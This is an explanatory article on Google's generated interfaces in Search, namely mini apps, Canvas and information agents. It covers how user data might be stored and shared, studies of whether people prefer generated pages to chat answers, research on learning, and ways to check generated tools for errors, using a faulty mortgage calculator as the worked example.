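Google has given only one schedule for mini apps, in May, when it said Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States would get them first. It has since released other features from the same announcement. Information agents reached Ultra subscribers on 12 June, according to Search Engine Journal, and one-off interactive answers launched worldwide in AI Mode in August. That month, Search Engine Journal still described mini apps as something Google had previewed at I/O. Google may have started a small test of them without announcing it.

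Some headlines suggest an earlier release. Search Engine Land's *Google lets you build your own app within Google Search*, published in May, first describes the feature as available "now", then gives Google's later timetable further down. Google also uses the name "mini-apps" for workflows that people build in the Gemini web app with an experimental tool called Opal, as its page *Create & manage AI mini-apps or custom workflows as Gems* explains. A tutorial on making Google mini-apps may well be about those workflows.

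Google hasn't announced a separate price for mini apps in Search. In its May post on subscriptions, Google (2026) introduced an Ultra plan at $100 a month and cut the price of the larger Ultra plan from $250 to $200. The post gives no price for Pro and doesn't list mini apps as a benefit of any plan. Someone who subscribes only for mini apps could pay for months before getting one.

### What the tracker would contain

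In Google's example, the user asks for a tracker to support a new health and wellness routine. Google doesn't explain how the tracker would use the reviews, maps and weather. Suppose a runner in Chicago wants to run outdoors three times a week and log each run. The map could show routes near home, and the forecast could help the runner choose between Saturday and Sunday. Reviews would be more useful for choosing a gym or a pair of shoes.

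News reports from the time of the conference describe tracker features that don't appear in Google's written description. SiliconANGLE mentioned exercise routines and a spreadsheet for calories. Tom's Guide's *Google Search just got the biggest makeover in nearly 30 years* (2026) added meal plans and calendar events, and Eadicicco reported in *Google is making its biggest change to the search bar in years* that the tracker could use apps connected to the person's Google account. These features may reflect a demonstration or a briefing rather than a settled list.

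### What happens when the user returns

If the runner logs 5 km on Tuesday and 8 km on Thursday, the tracker should still show those 13 km when the runner opens it the following Tuesday, along with an updated forecast. The runner should also be able to change the tracker without losing the log.

Software can save the log in the runner's browser or on a company's servers. Browser storage keeps the data on one device, so runs logged on a phone wouldn't appear on a laptop, and the runner could erase them by clearing the browser's data. Server storage makes the log available on every device and keeps it safe if the runner loses their phone, but Google would hold a record of the runner's exercise.

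Google hasn't said whether mini apps will save the log in the user's browser or on Google's servers. Servers seem more likely, because Google already saves AI Mode conversations to users' accounts. The instructions for Google's research prototype forbade browser storage, and the prototype doesn't show another way to save the log.

The forecast, by contrast, has to be updated, since last week's is no longer useful. Each time the runner opens the tracker, its code could request a new forecast from a weather service, which would be fast and wouldn't require an AI model. Reviews are harder to update this way because they are written in ordinary language. Search might have to look for new ones and have the model summarize them again, which would take longer and could change parts of the page the runner wanted to keep.

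When the tracker updates the weekend forecast, it should keep the weather it recorded for past runs, such as rain at 8°C on Thursday. The code therefore has to separate current conditions from the history of each run. Google promises "fresh, real-time sources" but hasn't explained how often the tracker would check them, or whether it would do so only when the user opens it.

Edits can damage the log too. If the runner asks for miles, the tracker should convert a total of 13 km to about 8.1 miles. If the model changed only the label, the tracker would show 13 miles instead. Developers usually prevent this by storing entries separately from the code and recording the unit with each entry.

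Adding a feature creates a different problem when earlier entries lack the data it uses. Suppose the runner adds heart rate in the second week, after two runs without it, and records 150 beats per minute on the next run. If the new code treats the missing values as zeros, it will calculate an average of 50 across the three runs instead of 150.

If Search rewrote the whole mini app for every change, as the prototype did with its pages, the first version might store distances under "distance" and the second might look for them under "km". The old entries would still exist, but the tracker would look empty. Search could prevent this by keeping the names of stored data fixed, or by checking that every old entry still appears after an edit. Google has said that people can return to a mini app and make progress, but it has not said how it will protect their entries when the code changes.

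### What Canvas already does

Canvas, a feature of AI Mode, is the closest thing to a mini app that people can use now. The user selects Canvas from a menu and describes a document or tool, and AI Mode builds it in a side panel. Google's *Use Canvas in AI Mode to get things done* describes a dashboard that an early tester made to show scholarship requirements, deadlines and dollar amounts. The user can try out the tool, look at its code and ask for changes.

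Canvas is free for anyone in the United States who uses AI Mode in English. It had been available on those terms for about three months by June 2026, according to Gadget Hacks' *Google Search AI Mode Interactive Diagrams*.

Canvas also saves work automatically. Google's help page *Create, plan, organize & collaborate with Canvas in AI Mode* lists a fitness schedule among its suggested projects and explains how to reopen a project from AI Mode history. Our runner could therefore make a simple version of the tracker today without a subscription.

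It is less certain how well it would work as a log. Google says Canvas saves changes automatically, but doesn't specify whether this includes numbers the user types into a generated tool. Saving a written schedule saves all of its text, but a tool may hold its entries only while the page is open, in which case Canvas could restore the tool with an empty log.

The undo button could also cause users to lose data. When a user undoes a change in Canvas, the AI Mode conversation goes back to the earlier version too. If Canvas stores a tool's entries as part of each version, a runner who changes the tracker's color on Monday and undoes the change on Friday could lose the runs logged in between. A good tracker would let the runner undo a design change without affecting the log.

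Canvas also uses live sources differently from the promised mini apps. It gathers recent information from the web when it builds a tool, but Google doesn't promise that the tool will update itself afterward. The runner can ask for a new forecast, but this is more work than opening a tracker that already has one.

Google may be building mini apps on top of Canvas. AgentUpdate's *Google Set to Remake Search with Agentic AI and Dynamic Mini-Apps* reports that users could reopen Google's demo dashboards from their AI Mode history, change them with follow-up prompts and share them by link. Canvas users can already do all of this. However, the article is an unsigned summary that doesn't name its source, so it is weak evidence for how the demonstration worked.

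### How information agents differ

An information agent works while the user is away. The runner could ask Search to watch for registration to open for a Chicago half marathon, and the agent would send a message when it found the news. Google says the user creates an agent by adding "keep me updated" to a search. The user can see all active agents in AI Mode's side panel.

The agent reports changes on the web, while the tracker holds the runner's own record. An agent could add the race date to the tracker, for example, but Google hasn't announced this. It has continued to expand agents separately. PPC Land's *Google expands search agents to all AI Mode languages for Ultra subscribers* covers one such expansion and still lists mini apps among Google's plans.

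| Feature | How it starts | What the user gets | Later updates | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off interactive answer | Search decides that one would help | A visual or tool inside an answer | None promised | Worldwide in AI Mode, in English |
| Canvas | The user selects it from a menu | A saved document or tool in a side panel | When the user asks for a change | Everyone in the US, in English |
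| Mini app | The user asks for a dashboard or tracker | A tool to reopen during a long task | From live sources, at unstated intervals | No release announced |
| Information agent | The user asks for updates on a topic | Messages with news and links | Whenever the agent finds something relevant | Ultra subscribers since June 2026 |

### Access to personal information

The tracker would be more useful if it could account for when the runner was free and which races they had entered. Google's Personal Intelligence feature already provides a way to supply such details to AI Mode. It tailors answers using a person's earlier searches, Maps activity and, with permission, information from other Google apps.

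In May, Google extended Personal Intelligence to nearly 200 countries and territories without requiring a subscription. Users could connect Gmail and Google Photos, and Google promised to add Calendar "soon". The calendar events that Tom's Guide mentioned would therefore have needed a connection that Google hadn't yet released.

Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, announced on 23 November that users could also choose to connect Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app. Wallet became available first, with the other two due within weeks, according to the Japanese site ケータイ Watch's *Google検索「AIモード」、Googleウォレットやドライブと連携できるように* (2026). The runner's Gmail might contain a race confirmation, and their Drive might contain a training plan.

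A watch or fitness service would be a better source, because it could supply the distance and time of each run. Without one, the runner would have to type these in. In July, Google introduced a separate system in the United States for linking services to AI Mode (Mistry and Araújo, 2026, *Connect more of your apps to Search*). A fitness service could in principle use it.

Google hasn't confirmed that mini apps will use either system. It described Personal Intelligence and mini apps in separate parts of its May announcement, and only the news reports connect the tracker with personal apps.

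The permission for Personal Intelligence is also broad. Google explains on its AI Mode help page that anyone who connects Gmail or Photos gives access to all of its "Search services", which include Search, Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. The runner therefore couldn't let the tracker look for race confirmations in Gmail without giving Shopping access to the same account. A mini app could have a narrower permission, such as reading only messages about races, but Google hasn't described one.

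Users must be at least 18 to connect these apps and can disconnect them at any time. It isn't clear what would happen to information a mini app had already copied. If the tracker had saved a race date from an email, disconnecting Gmail would stop the tracker from reading more messages but might not delete the date.

### Storing, sharing and deleting the data

Google hasn't published rules for the data in mini apps. Its rules for AI Mode and Canvas are the best available guide, although Google warned on both help pages in June 2026 that it was changing the settings they describe.

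In AI Mode, people who turn off their history can still ask questions but can't return to earlier searches. If mini apps follow the same rule, the runner will have to let Google keep a history to have a tracker at all.

A search that the user deletes from AI Mode history may remain for up to 24 hours in My Activity, the wider record of what a person does on Google. If the search began in an AI Overview, the user may also have to delete an entry from Search history. Google doesn't say whether deleting the conversation that produced a mini app would also delete the runner's log.

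Google also uses people's interactions with AI Mode to improve its models, and human reviewers see some of that data. The company says it disconnects the data from users' accounts first and uses automated tools to remove identifying and sensitive information. A running log would be hard for those tools to anonymize, because a route that starts and ends at the same house every morning can identify the runner even without a name or an account.

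Sharing raises the same concern. Canvas users can share a project with or without its AI Mode response. The runner might want to give a friend the tracker's design without the log. AgentUpdate reports that people who received a link to a dashboard shown in a demo could customize it but couldn't share their own version. The article doesn't mention whether the link included the first user's entries.

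A subscriber who cancels might lose access to the tracker, and Google hasn't said whether the log would remain available. In June, Gadget Hacks noted that Google also hadn't said whether people could export the tools that Search generates.

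## Judging whether people prefer the result

Google doesn't appear to have published a user study of the interactive answers in Search, so the evidence comes from research prototypes. In two large comparisons, people strongly preferred a generated page to a chatbot's answer to the same prompt. There is less research on whether such pages help people finish tasks or learn, and so far those benefits look smaller and less certain.

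### Google's comparison of five formats

In their main experiment, Leviathan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt: a page from their prototype, a page that a web developer built for that prompt, the top Google Search result, a markdown answer and a plain-text answer. A markdown answer is the usual chatbot reply, with headings, lists and tables.

The researchers used the same two sets of prompts as in their tests of the instructions. For the first, they drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive, leaving 92. The second is their own set of 100 information-seeking prompts, ranging from "Taylor Swift" to "how to make a good homemade pizza crust with a regular oven". Raters saw two responses side by side and could prefer either one or neither. Two raters judged each pair, so each comparison rests on roughly 184 judgments for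 the first set and 200 for the second.

| Generated page compared with | Prompts | Generated page preferred | No preference | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert page | LMArena | 35.3% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| Expert page | Information-seeking | 30.0% | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| Markdown answer | LMArena | 82.8% | 3.3% | 13.9% |
| Markdown answer | Information-seeking | 90.5% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Top search result | LMArena | 90.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
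| Top search result | Information-seeking | 73.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Plain text | LMArena | 97.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Plain text | Information-seeking | 95.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Some of the researchers' own prompts favored the generated page over markdown. At least nine of the 100, such as "coloring app for 6 year olds", ask for a game, an interactive tool or a web page, which a text answer can't provide. But these prompts don't explain the result, because even if the generated page won all 18 judgments on them, it also won 163 of the other 182, or about 90%.

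The generated page did much better against the top search result on the LMArena prompts than on the second set. People wrote the LMArena prompts for a chatbot, and a search engine may find no page that fits a long instruction. The second set has more queries that a website can answer directly, such as "Marie Curie" and "map of the world". The researchers also thought the mix of prompts was the likely reason for the gap.

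Raters also preferred the websites to the markdown answers, the AI's usual formatted replies, by 52.2% to 44.4% on the LMArena prompts and 60.0% to 36.0% on the others. So they weren't simply choosing AI over the web.

### How close the prototype came to experts

The researchers hired 18 web developers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to make the expert pages and paid them $100 to $130 per page. Each page took three to five hours on average. The developers could use AI tools, and some said they had. The researchers released the pages as a public dataset called PAGEN so others can compare their systems with the same human work.

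These developers were experts at making websites but not in the subjects of the prompts. They had written guidelines to make a highly interactive page with two to five sections and no "walls of text", and the prototype gives the model similar instructions. The researchers declined all follow-up questions, so a developer who received the prompt "green things" had to guess what the person wanted, just as the model did. A company that worked on a page for weeks, with a subject specialist and test users, could probably make a better one than either the developers or the model.

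In their abstract, Leviathan and colleagues describe the generated pages as worse than the expert ones but "at least comparable in 50% of cases". The 50% combines the 35.3% of judgments in which the rater preferred the generated page with the 14.7% in which the rater had no preference. On the information-seeking prompts, the same sum is 44.5% (30.0% + 14.5%). If ties also count for the expert pages, those were at least comparable in 64.7% of judgments on the first set and 70.0% on the second.

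Experts led on the LMArena prompts by 50.0% to 35.3%. This 14.7-point lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 13 points. That margin treats all 184 judgments as independent, but two raters who look at the same pair will often agree for the same reasons, so the true margin is wider and chance could explain the lead. The 25.5-point lead on the second set is too large for chance to explain.

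The usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, reports a narrower gap, with people choosing the expert page 56% of the time and the generated page 43%. He was writing about the earlier version of the paper, which Google released the day it launched the model, and his figures match neither set of prompts in the tables above. They leave only 1% for ties, so that version may have handled ties differently.

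Nielsen also argued that the top search result is the fairer human-made comparison, because nobody can commission a $100 page for every query. His argument holds for a request as specific as a jog from one hotel in Singapore, but less so for a mortgage calculator, which a company can build carefully once and offer to millions of people. He predicted that AI would overtake human designers on simple problems like these by late 2026, and anyone with a newer model could use PAGEN to check.

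### What the Elo scores add

On the LMArena prompts, generated pages had an Elo score of 1736.2 and markdown answers 1437.7, a gap of 298.5 points. The formula used earlier for the instruction tests turns this gap into an expected score:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−298.5/400)) ≈ 0.85

Based on the Elo scores, the generated page should get about 85% of the points, counting a tie as half. It won 82.8% of the raters' comparisons and tied 3.3%, which gives it about 84%. The two figures are close because both come from the same choices, so the Elo score isn't separate evidence that raters prefer the page.

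Elo scores fit other comparisons less well because each format has a single score to account for its results against all four opponents. On the information-seeking prompts, the generated page's 303-point lead over the top search result predicts a win rate of about 85%, but its actual win rate was 77%.

On the LMArena prompts, Markdown scores 85.5 points higher than the top search result, yet raters preferred the website when they compared the two directly. A lead of that size predicts that Markdown would win about 62% of direct comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Markdown scores higher partly because it beat plain text by 81.1% to 1.1%, while the websites beat plain text by only 58.9% to 38.3%. Many of those websites must have been poor matches for the prompt, since raters preferred plain text 38.3% of the time. The direct result is a better guide than the scores for comparing two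 particular formats.

### What the raters did not have to do

The researchers prepared every response in advance, so nobody in the experiment waited for a page, and they told readers that generation time played no part in the ratings. In ordinary use, a markdown answer starts to appear within seconds, long before the prototype's page is ready. To cancel the generated page's lead over markdown, about 42% of the raters who chose it on the LMArena prompts would have had to switch to markdown, and about 46% on the other prompts. A two-minute wait might well make that many raters switch when the question is "is 897 prime?", but probably not when it is about a two-week trip to Japan.

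The raters didn't have to use the pages for anything. For the prompt "how do I prepare my home for earthquakes", a rater could prefer the guide with better pictures without noticing that it never mentions the gas supply. Someone who had to write a list of preparations from each guide might notice the omission. The ratings are also weak evidence of whether the facts were right.

All the researchers worked at Google, which had an interest in the outcome. They wrote the prototype's instructions and chose the second set of prompts, and the two overlap. The published instructions specify what the model should search for when a user is traveling to a conference, and one test prompt comes from someone visiting Singapore for a conference. The researchers may have refined the instructions on prompts much like the ones they later tested. The LMArena prompts are less prone to this problem because the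 researchers sampled them at random, and the preference over markdown was about eight points lower with those prompts.

The search results in the test may also have been weaker than the best pages on the web. The top result may not be a tool page, meaning a page whose main value is a working tool. For "tower of hanoi", a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, it could be an encyclopedia article even if a playable version appears further down. The researchers didn't report results for tool pages separately, so the 73.5% doesn't show how a generated calculator would compare with a good existing one.

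The researchers also did not include a whole results page among the five formats they tested. Without generative UI, Search users still get a choice of links, often with images and an AI Overview, and that page is the real alternative to a generated answer.

### A test against two chatbots

Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Georgia Tech (2025) reached a similar result in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*. Their system used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to produce an interface in several stages. The model first writes a specification of what the interface should do. Next it maps the views a user can move between and the states of each part, such as whether a menu is open or closed. Then it writes the code, for which it can use ready-made components such as maps and charts.

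The model also writes a scoring guide for each request. For a question about quantum physics, one item on the guide is whether the interactive models demonstrate wave-particle duality. The system scores several candidates out of 100, and the model rewrites the best one using its evaluation. This repeats until a candidate scores at least 90 or five rounds have passed.

For the test, Claude 3.7 wrote 100 prompts spread evenly over ten areas, including education, business strategy and data analysis. Half were shorter than 15 words, such as "How can I learn piano effectively?", and half described circumstances in detail. The researchers recruited 428 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. All were native English speakers in the United States who had a degree and regularly used chatbots.

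Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided the result. They chose an overall winner and compared the pair on seven qualities, including clarity, appearance and how efficiently a user could reach their goal. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.525 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers discarded the work of people who failed trap questions, such as an instruction to select the same option throughout.

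| Generated interface compared with | Generated interface preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 chat | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-4o chat | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| An interface Claude 3.7 made when simply asked for one | 75% | 8% | 17% |

The abstract reports "up to a 72% improvement in human preference". This figure matches the gap between 84% and 12%, so it is a lead of 72 percentage points over the weaker chatbot. It doesn't mean that 72% of people preferred the interface, or that they liked it 72% more. The paper's "58.0% higher win rate" is likewise the difference between 75% and 17%. The lead over OpenAI's GPT-4o was 39 points.

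If ties count as half a win, the interface scored 86% against Claude chat, close to the 84% that Google's prototype scored against markdown. Two teams using different models, prompts and raters therefore found a preference of about the same size. GPT-4o did better than Claude against the interface, which suggests that the size of the preference also depends on how good the text is.

In 26% of its answers, Claude produced an artifact, a separate document or small program displayed beside the chat. The researchers removed the artifacts to keep the comparison to text, so some of those answers may have lost their most useful part. Removing them can't explain the whole difference between the chatbots, however. Even if the generated interface won on all 26 affected prompts, it also won on 58 of the other 74, or 78%, compared with 69% against GPT-4o.

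### Where chat held its own

People preferred the generated interface to GPT-4o by 80% to 13% on appearance, but by only 54% to 41% on efficiency. The efficiency figures reflect people's opinions about which would save them effort, since nobody timed the participants.

Participants' comments also tended to favor the generated interface. Appearance and engagement were the most common theme, at 23.4% of comments, and 83.3% of those favored the generated interface. Among comments about relevance and efficiency, 59.0% did. On the question "How do I conduct market research?", people described the generated version as more professional, even though many thought both answers were reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished layout may make people trust wrong information.

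People also preferred the generated interface in 93.8% of comparisons about data analysis and visualization but only 50.0% about advanced AI and machine learning, where the researchers thought a linear explanation suited the mathematics. These percentages are rough because each area had only ten prompts. The interface was preferred in 73% of comparisons with short prompts and 80% with detailed ones, and for a high school mathematics curriculum people liked the plain list of steps. The system built an interface for every prompt, and the researchers suggest that a future version should first decide whether one would help.

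Chat came much closer to matching the generated interface when people brought their own questions. In a second study, 76 participants each supplied five queries of the kind they normally give a chatbot, then compared two answers to each. They preferred the generated interface for 50.8% of the 380 queries and chat for 41.1%, with 8.2% ties. That is a gap of about 34 Elo points, compared with about 315 between the interface and Claude chat on the prepared prompts.

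The 9.7-point lead in the second study is about the same size as its margin of error, even before allowing for each person contributing five queries, though Chen and colleagues call it a "clear advantage". It is hard to tell why the lead shrank, because the researchers changed both the model and the source of the queries. The second study used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both formats, and it may have written worse interfaces than Claude. The second study also used people's own queries, which included more personal and emotional requests. These people knew what they had wanted from an answer, while the first group could only imagine it.

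Preferences also varied among participants. About 30% chose the interface for at least four of their five queries, and about 18% chose chat that often. The remaining half or so had no strong preference. A product could please more people by learning which group each person belongs to.

Most evaluations aren't designed to detect such differences. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) argues that much research on generated interfaces still relies on measures of the code, or on a few raters and a small set of examples. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had 20 people all judge the same 600 pairs of generated phone screens, which is a better design for studying taste. With only two raters per pair, as in Google's study, researchers can't easily tell a divisive page from a mediocre one.

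The people in both of Chen and colleagues' studies saw finished interfaces, produced through rounds of improvement that could take several minutes. A version of the system that wrote the interface in one pass lost to the full version by 78% to 17%. Search can't keep a user waiting through five rewrites, and the researchers didn't have people compare the one-pass version with chat, so the 84% may overstate how much people would like an interface that arrives quickly.

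### Fewer exchanges, but not always less time

*When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026), from the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research, compares generated forms with text conversations for tasks such as booking a flight or changing a reservation. Six people worked through 100 tasks, with three using the form and three using text for each task. The system generated the forms live, so people had to wait for them. For 85 of the tasks, at least two of the three people using the form found the wait acceptable.

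This is the most direct evidence that a delay doesn't have to ruin the experience. But the participants were earning $30 an hour and had no quick text answer as an alternative, whereas people using Search can leave at any moment.

The form reduced the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. With text, people may have to give the travel date, the cabin and the seat in separate messages, whereas a form lets them enter all three at once. The count doesn't measure how much time people saved, because a form with ten fields counts as one exchange however long it takes to fill in.

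The researchers also limited the comparison to tasks for which four different models had each produced a usable form in all three attempts. In a separate check of 1,200 sessions with a simulated user, 416 ended without any valid use of the form, sometimes because of the form and sometimes because of the simulated user. The figure of 1.2 exchanges therefore describes tasks for which models reliably produce usable forms.

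Across all 300 tasks in a wider test, including those where the form failed, the benefit was modest. A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On average over nine models, the form-based system's completion rate was about 4 to 7 percentage points higher than those of three text-based systems. With the smallest model, it did worse than all three. A simulated user operated the forms here too. The systems also differed in more than their interfaces, so the forms may not explain all of the improvement.

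Other studies suggest that a generated tool saves time mainly when people use it again. *TaskArtisan* (2026) tests a data analysis system in which users assemble small generated tools and can reuse them. People spent 4.3 minutes on the repeated steps with the tools and 7.8 with a chat interface, but setting up the analysis took significantly longer with the tools. Overall, they took 25.3 minutes with the tools and 21.9 with chat, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten of 12 people finished every step with the tools and seven of 12 with chat, which is encouraging but could also be due to chance in so small a group.

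The totals imply about 14 minutes of setup with chat and 21 with the tools, so a user of the tools would spend roughly seven more minutes on setup but save three and a half each time they repeated the analysis. After two repetitions, the two methods would have taken about the same total time. The extra setup is therefore easier to justify for something like a fitness tracker that its owner opens every week, provided it keeps working. It is harder to justify for a tool that someone uses once and closes, unless the tool needs hardly any setup.

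*TaskLens* (2025) reports a similar pattern for simplified, generated versions of the controls in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Beginners were no faster with the generated controls than with the standard ones on their first task, but they were significantly faster on their second. The researchers attribute this to the second task being harder, though practice with the new controls may also have contributed.

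Controls and charts aren't always easier to use than text. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions. People reported a higher workload with the dashboard and took about as long with either. The difference in workload varied with the complexity of the task, so a designer couldn't pick one format for every job. The study applies to the choice between graphics and conversation, not to the quality of generated code.

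### Liking a lesson and learning from it

Google often uses school subjects to demonstrate generated interfaces, where preference is a particularly poor measure of learning. A student can enjoy a simulation, or use it to get the right answer, and still be unable to solve the next problem alone.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments, describes one at the Technical University of Munich. Researchers assigned 452 beginning programmers to work on a Java exercise with an AI tutor, with ChatGPT or with neither. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but a supervised test without help showed that they had learned no more than the students who worked alone. The experiment didn't involve generated interfaces, but a page that solves a problem for the student could have the same effect.

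A separate team from the one that tested the two chatbots compared interactive and ordinary chatbot replies directly in *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the interactive version, students had to scratch off a cover with the mouse to reveal hints and explanations. Eight doctoral students in computer science studied one mathematical proof with each version. They clearly preferred the interactive one and said it helped them focus. Their average quiz score was 80.0% with the interactive version and 77.5% with the ordinary one. Each quiz had ten questions, so the difference is two more correct answers among all eight students.

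A larger experiment used a different comparison. In *An experimental evaluation of an AI-powered interactive learning platform*, Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2026) divided 60 American students aged 15 to 18 into two groups. One group used a digital textbook chapter, and the other used Learn Your Way, a Google research platform that turns such a chapter into interactive text, slides, audio lessons and diagrams. The students who used the platform had better learning outcomes and a more positive experience.

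Unlike the textbook, Learn Your Way also quizzed students as they read and gave them feedback. Answering questions is well known to help memory, so a plain page with the same quizzes might have produced much of the gain. The experiment didn't include a group that used such a page, or one that used a chatbot. It supports using interactive lessons in place of a textbook chapter, but it doesn't show whether Search should answer a student's question with a simulation or with a few paragraphs of text.

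The research closest to the simulations in Search has so far measured only what teachers think. *Harnessing Generative UI for Education* (Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that builds a simulation with hints, feedback and five levels of increasing difficulty. Twelve teachers requested 36 simulations, and the researchers judged 33 of them good enough to show. The teachers rated all 33 at 7 or higher for usability, with an average above 8.1. In a second test, with 40 topics that included the pH scale, other teachers accepted 86% of the simulations they saw. Physics and chemistry simulations did best. Biology simulations did worse because topics such as the stages of cell division involve more memorizing and give students less to adjust.

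The teachers saw a favorable selection of simulations. In the first test, the system made five versions of each simulation and Google's own raters picked the best. In the second, teachers saw only simulations that had passed automated checks. Even with a carefully prepared plan, 3.5% passed all of those checks at the first attempt, and 69.3% did after ten rounds of correction. A student who types "ph scale" into Search gets whatever the model produces, with no one choosing the best of five versions first.

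Kovshov and colleagues acknowledge that the most important evidence they lack is about how much students learn, and they are launching a pilot in schools to measure it.

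## Checking that the result is correct

People who compare two pages by looking at them, as the raters in Google's study did, may well prefer the one with a mistake. They can easily see that a map has failed to load, but a loan calculator whose answer is $30 too low looks the same as one that works.

| Failure | What the user sees | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't run | A blank area, or a button that does nothing | Try every control once |
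| The code calculates wrongly | A believable number | Enter a case with a known answer |
| A fact is false or out of date | An ordinary label, price or date | Find the original source and its date |
| A simulation leaves out something important | Smooth, convincing movement | Look for the assumptions behind it |
| A claim has no visible source | Nothing unusual | Search for the claim separately |

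### Code that does not run

Leviathan and colleagues ran their research prototype with five Gemini models. All five are older than AI Mode's current default, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Gemini model | Output errors, LMArena prompts | Elo score, LMArena prompts | Output errors, information-seeking prompts | Elo score, information-seeking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
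| 2.0 Flash-Lite | 60% | 1183 | 1% | 1243 |
| 2.0 Flash | 29% | 1333 | 0% | 1362 |
| 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1624 | 0% | 1578 |
| 2.5 Pro | 0% | 1654 | 0% | 1579 |
| 3 | 0% | 1707 | 0% | 1739 |

On the LMArena prompts, errors disappeared with the 2.5 models and the Elo scores rose sharply. The paper doesn't define an output error or explain why the two oldest models failed so much more often on these prompts than on the others. But it describes the remaining errors as faults in the HTML, CSS and JavaScript, so the percentages probably count broken pages. They don't measure factual or mathematical accuracy, so a calculator that ran but used the wrong formula would presumably count as error-free.

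Fewer broken pages can't fully explain why raters preferred the newer models. On the information-seeking prompts, neither 2.0 Flash nor 2.5 Flash produced any errors, yet 2.5 Flash scored 216 Elo points higher, which implies that it would win about 78% of comparisons between the two.

A model with a measured error rate of 0% can still fail. If its true error rate were 3% and it made one page for each of the 92 LMArena prompts, it would get through the whole set without an error about 6% of the time.

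A page can also load properly but fail to respond to the user. *I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could write 201 interactive science apps based on research papers. A test program tried to build each app, then clicked its buttons, moved its sliders and checked for changes in the page. Depending on the subject, 78% to 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's apps built successfully, but the model's interaction rate was only 28% to 48%. The best model, GPT-5.4, built nearly all its apps and had an interaction rate of 48% to 66%.

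The paper's formula counts an app as interactive if any action changes the page. But the published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of apps, so they are more likely to be the average share of actions that had an effect.

The test program could also miss some working simulations, because it looked for changes in the page's structure, and a simulation drawn on an HTML canvas can move without changing it. But the program would pass a slider that updated a loan payment to the wrong amount. The models had one attempt and no tools, whereas Google says Search uses agentic coding, so these rates may be worse than those in Search.

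### A mortgage calculator that runs and is wrong

A mortgage calculator, one of Google's own examples of a generated tool, can give a wrong answer without any visible fault. The loan formula from earlier gives the monthly payment M:

M = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For a loan (P) of $300,000 over 30 years at a nominal annual rate of 6%, the monthly rate r is 0.06 ÷ 12 = 0.005 and the number of payments n is 360:

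M = 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ (1 − 1.005^−360) ≈ $1,798.65

A nominal rate is the annual rate before compounding, while an effective rate includes it. Interest of 0.5% a month compounds to about 6.17% a year, so a nominal rate of 6% is an effective rate of 6.17%. If the code treats 6% as the effective rate, it will look for a monthly rate that compounds to exactly 6%:

r = 1.06^(1/12) − 1 ≈ 0.004868

The payment then comes out at about $1,768. The conversion is standard and would be right for a rate quoted as effective, so a person reading the code might not notice the problem. The borrower would underestimate the cost of the loan by about $11,000 over 30 years.

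Comparing the calculator's result with a known answer can expose the mistake. Someone who already has a fixed-rate loan can enter its original amount, rate and term, then compare the result with the principal and interest on their statement. They can also check the first month's interest with mental arithmetic. On $300,000 at 0.5% a month, it is $1,500, but a payment schedule from the faulty calculator would show about $1,460.

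Testing extreme inputs can reveal different mistakes. At an interest rate of 0%, the payment should be $300,000 ÷ 360, or $833.33. The formula gives 0 ÷ 0 at that rate, so code that doesn't handle zero separately may display "NaN", short for "not a number". But this test won't reveal the confusion between nominal and effective rates, because both are zero.

Testing the faulty loan calculator at a very high interest rate will reveal its error. At 24% a year, the first month's interest on a $300,000 loan is 2%, or $6,000, so the debt would grow with any smaller payment. The correct monthly payment is about $6,005. The faulty calculator gives about $5,435, which would never pay off the loan.

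The user can also enter the same loan in a bank's calculator, leaving out property tax and insurance, which some calculators add. If both tools show only principal and interest, a $30 difference is too large to come from rounding. Asking the AI model to check its own answer is a weaker test, because it may repeat its mistake.

*InteractScience* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found many calculation errors in generated science demonstrations. The researchers gave 30 models detailed plans for 150 demonstrations and tested the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's demonstrations completed 87% of the scripted sequences of clicks and other actions but passed only 35% of the stricter functional tests. The researchers also inspected 90 demonstrations from three models by hand. Of these, 53% had errors of logic or science, 48% had wrong numbers or parameters, and some had both.

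Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, and some of the automated tests were faulty. The study's finding that a working page may still be scientifically wrong is more likely to hold for newer models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between a demonstration's functional score and its score for visual and scientific correctness was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In one example, a simulation of a weight on a spring closely resembled the original but drew the spring incorrectly.

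A checklist made such errors easier to catch. When an AI judge had a picture of the correct demonstration and a list of points to inspect, its scores had a 0.88 correlation with those of human experts. With only the picture, the correlation fell to 0.38 because the judge favored pages that merely looked right.

### Simulations that leave too much out

All simulations simplify, sometimes unavoidably. In a model of the solar system drawn to scale, if the Earth is one pixel wide, the sun is 109 pixels wide and about 11,700 pixels away, which is several screen widths. A model that fits on one screen has to shrink the distances or enlarge the planets. This does little harm if the change is labeled.

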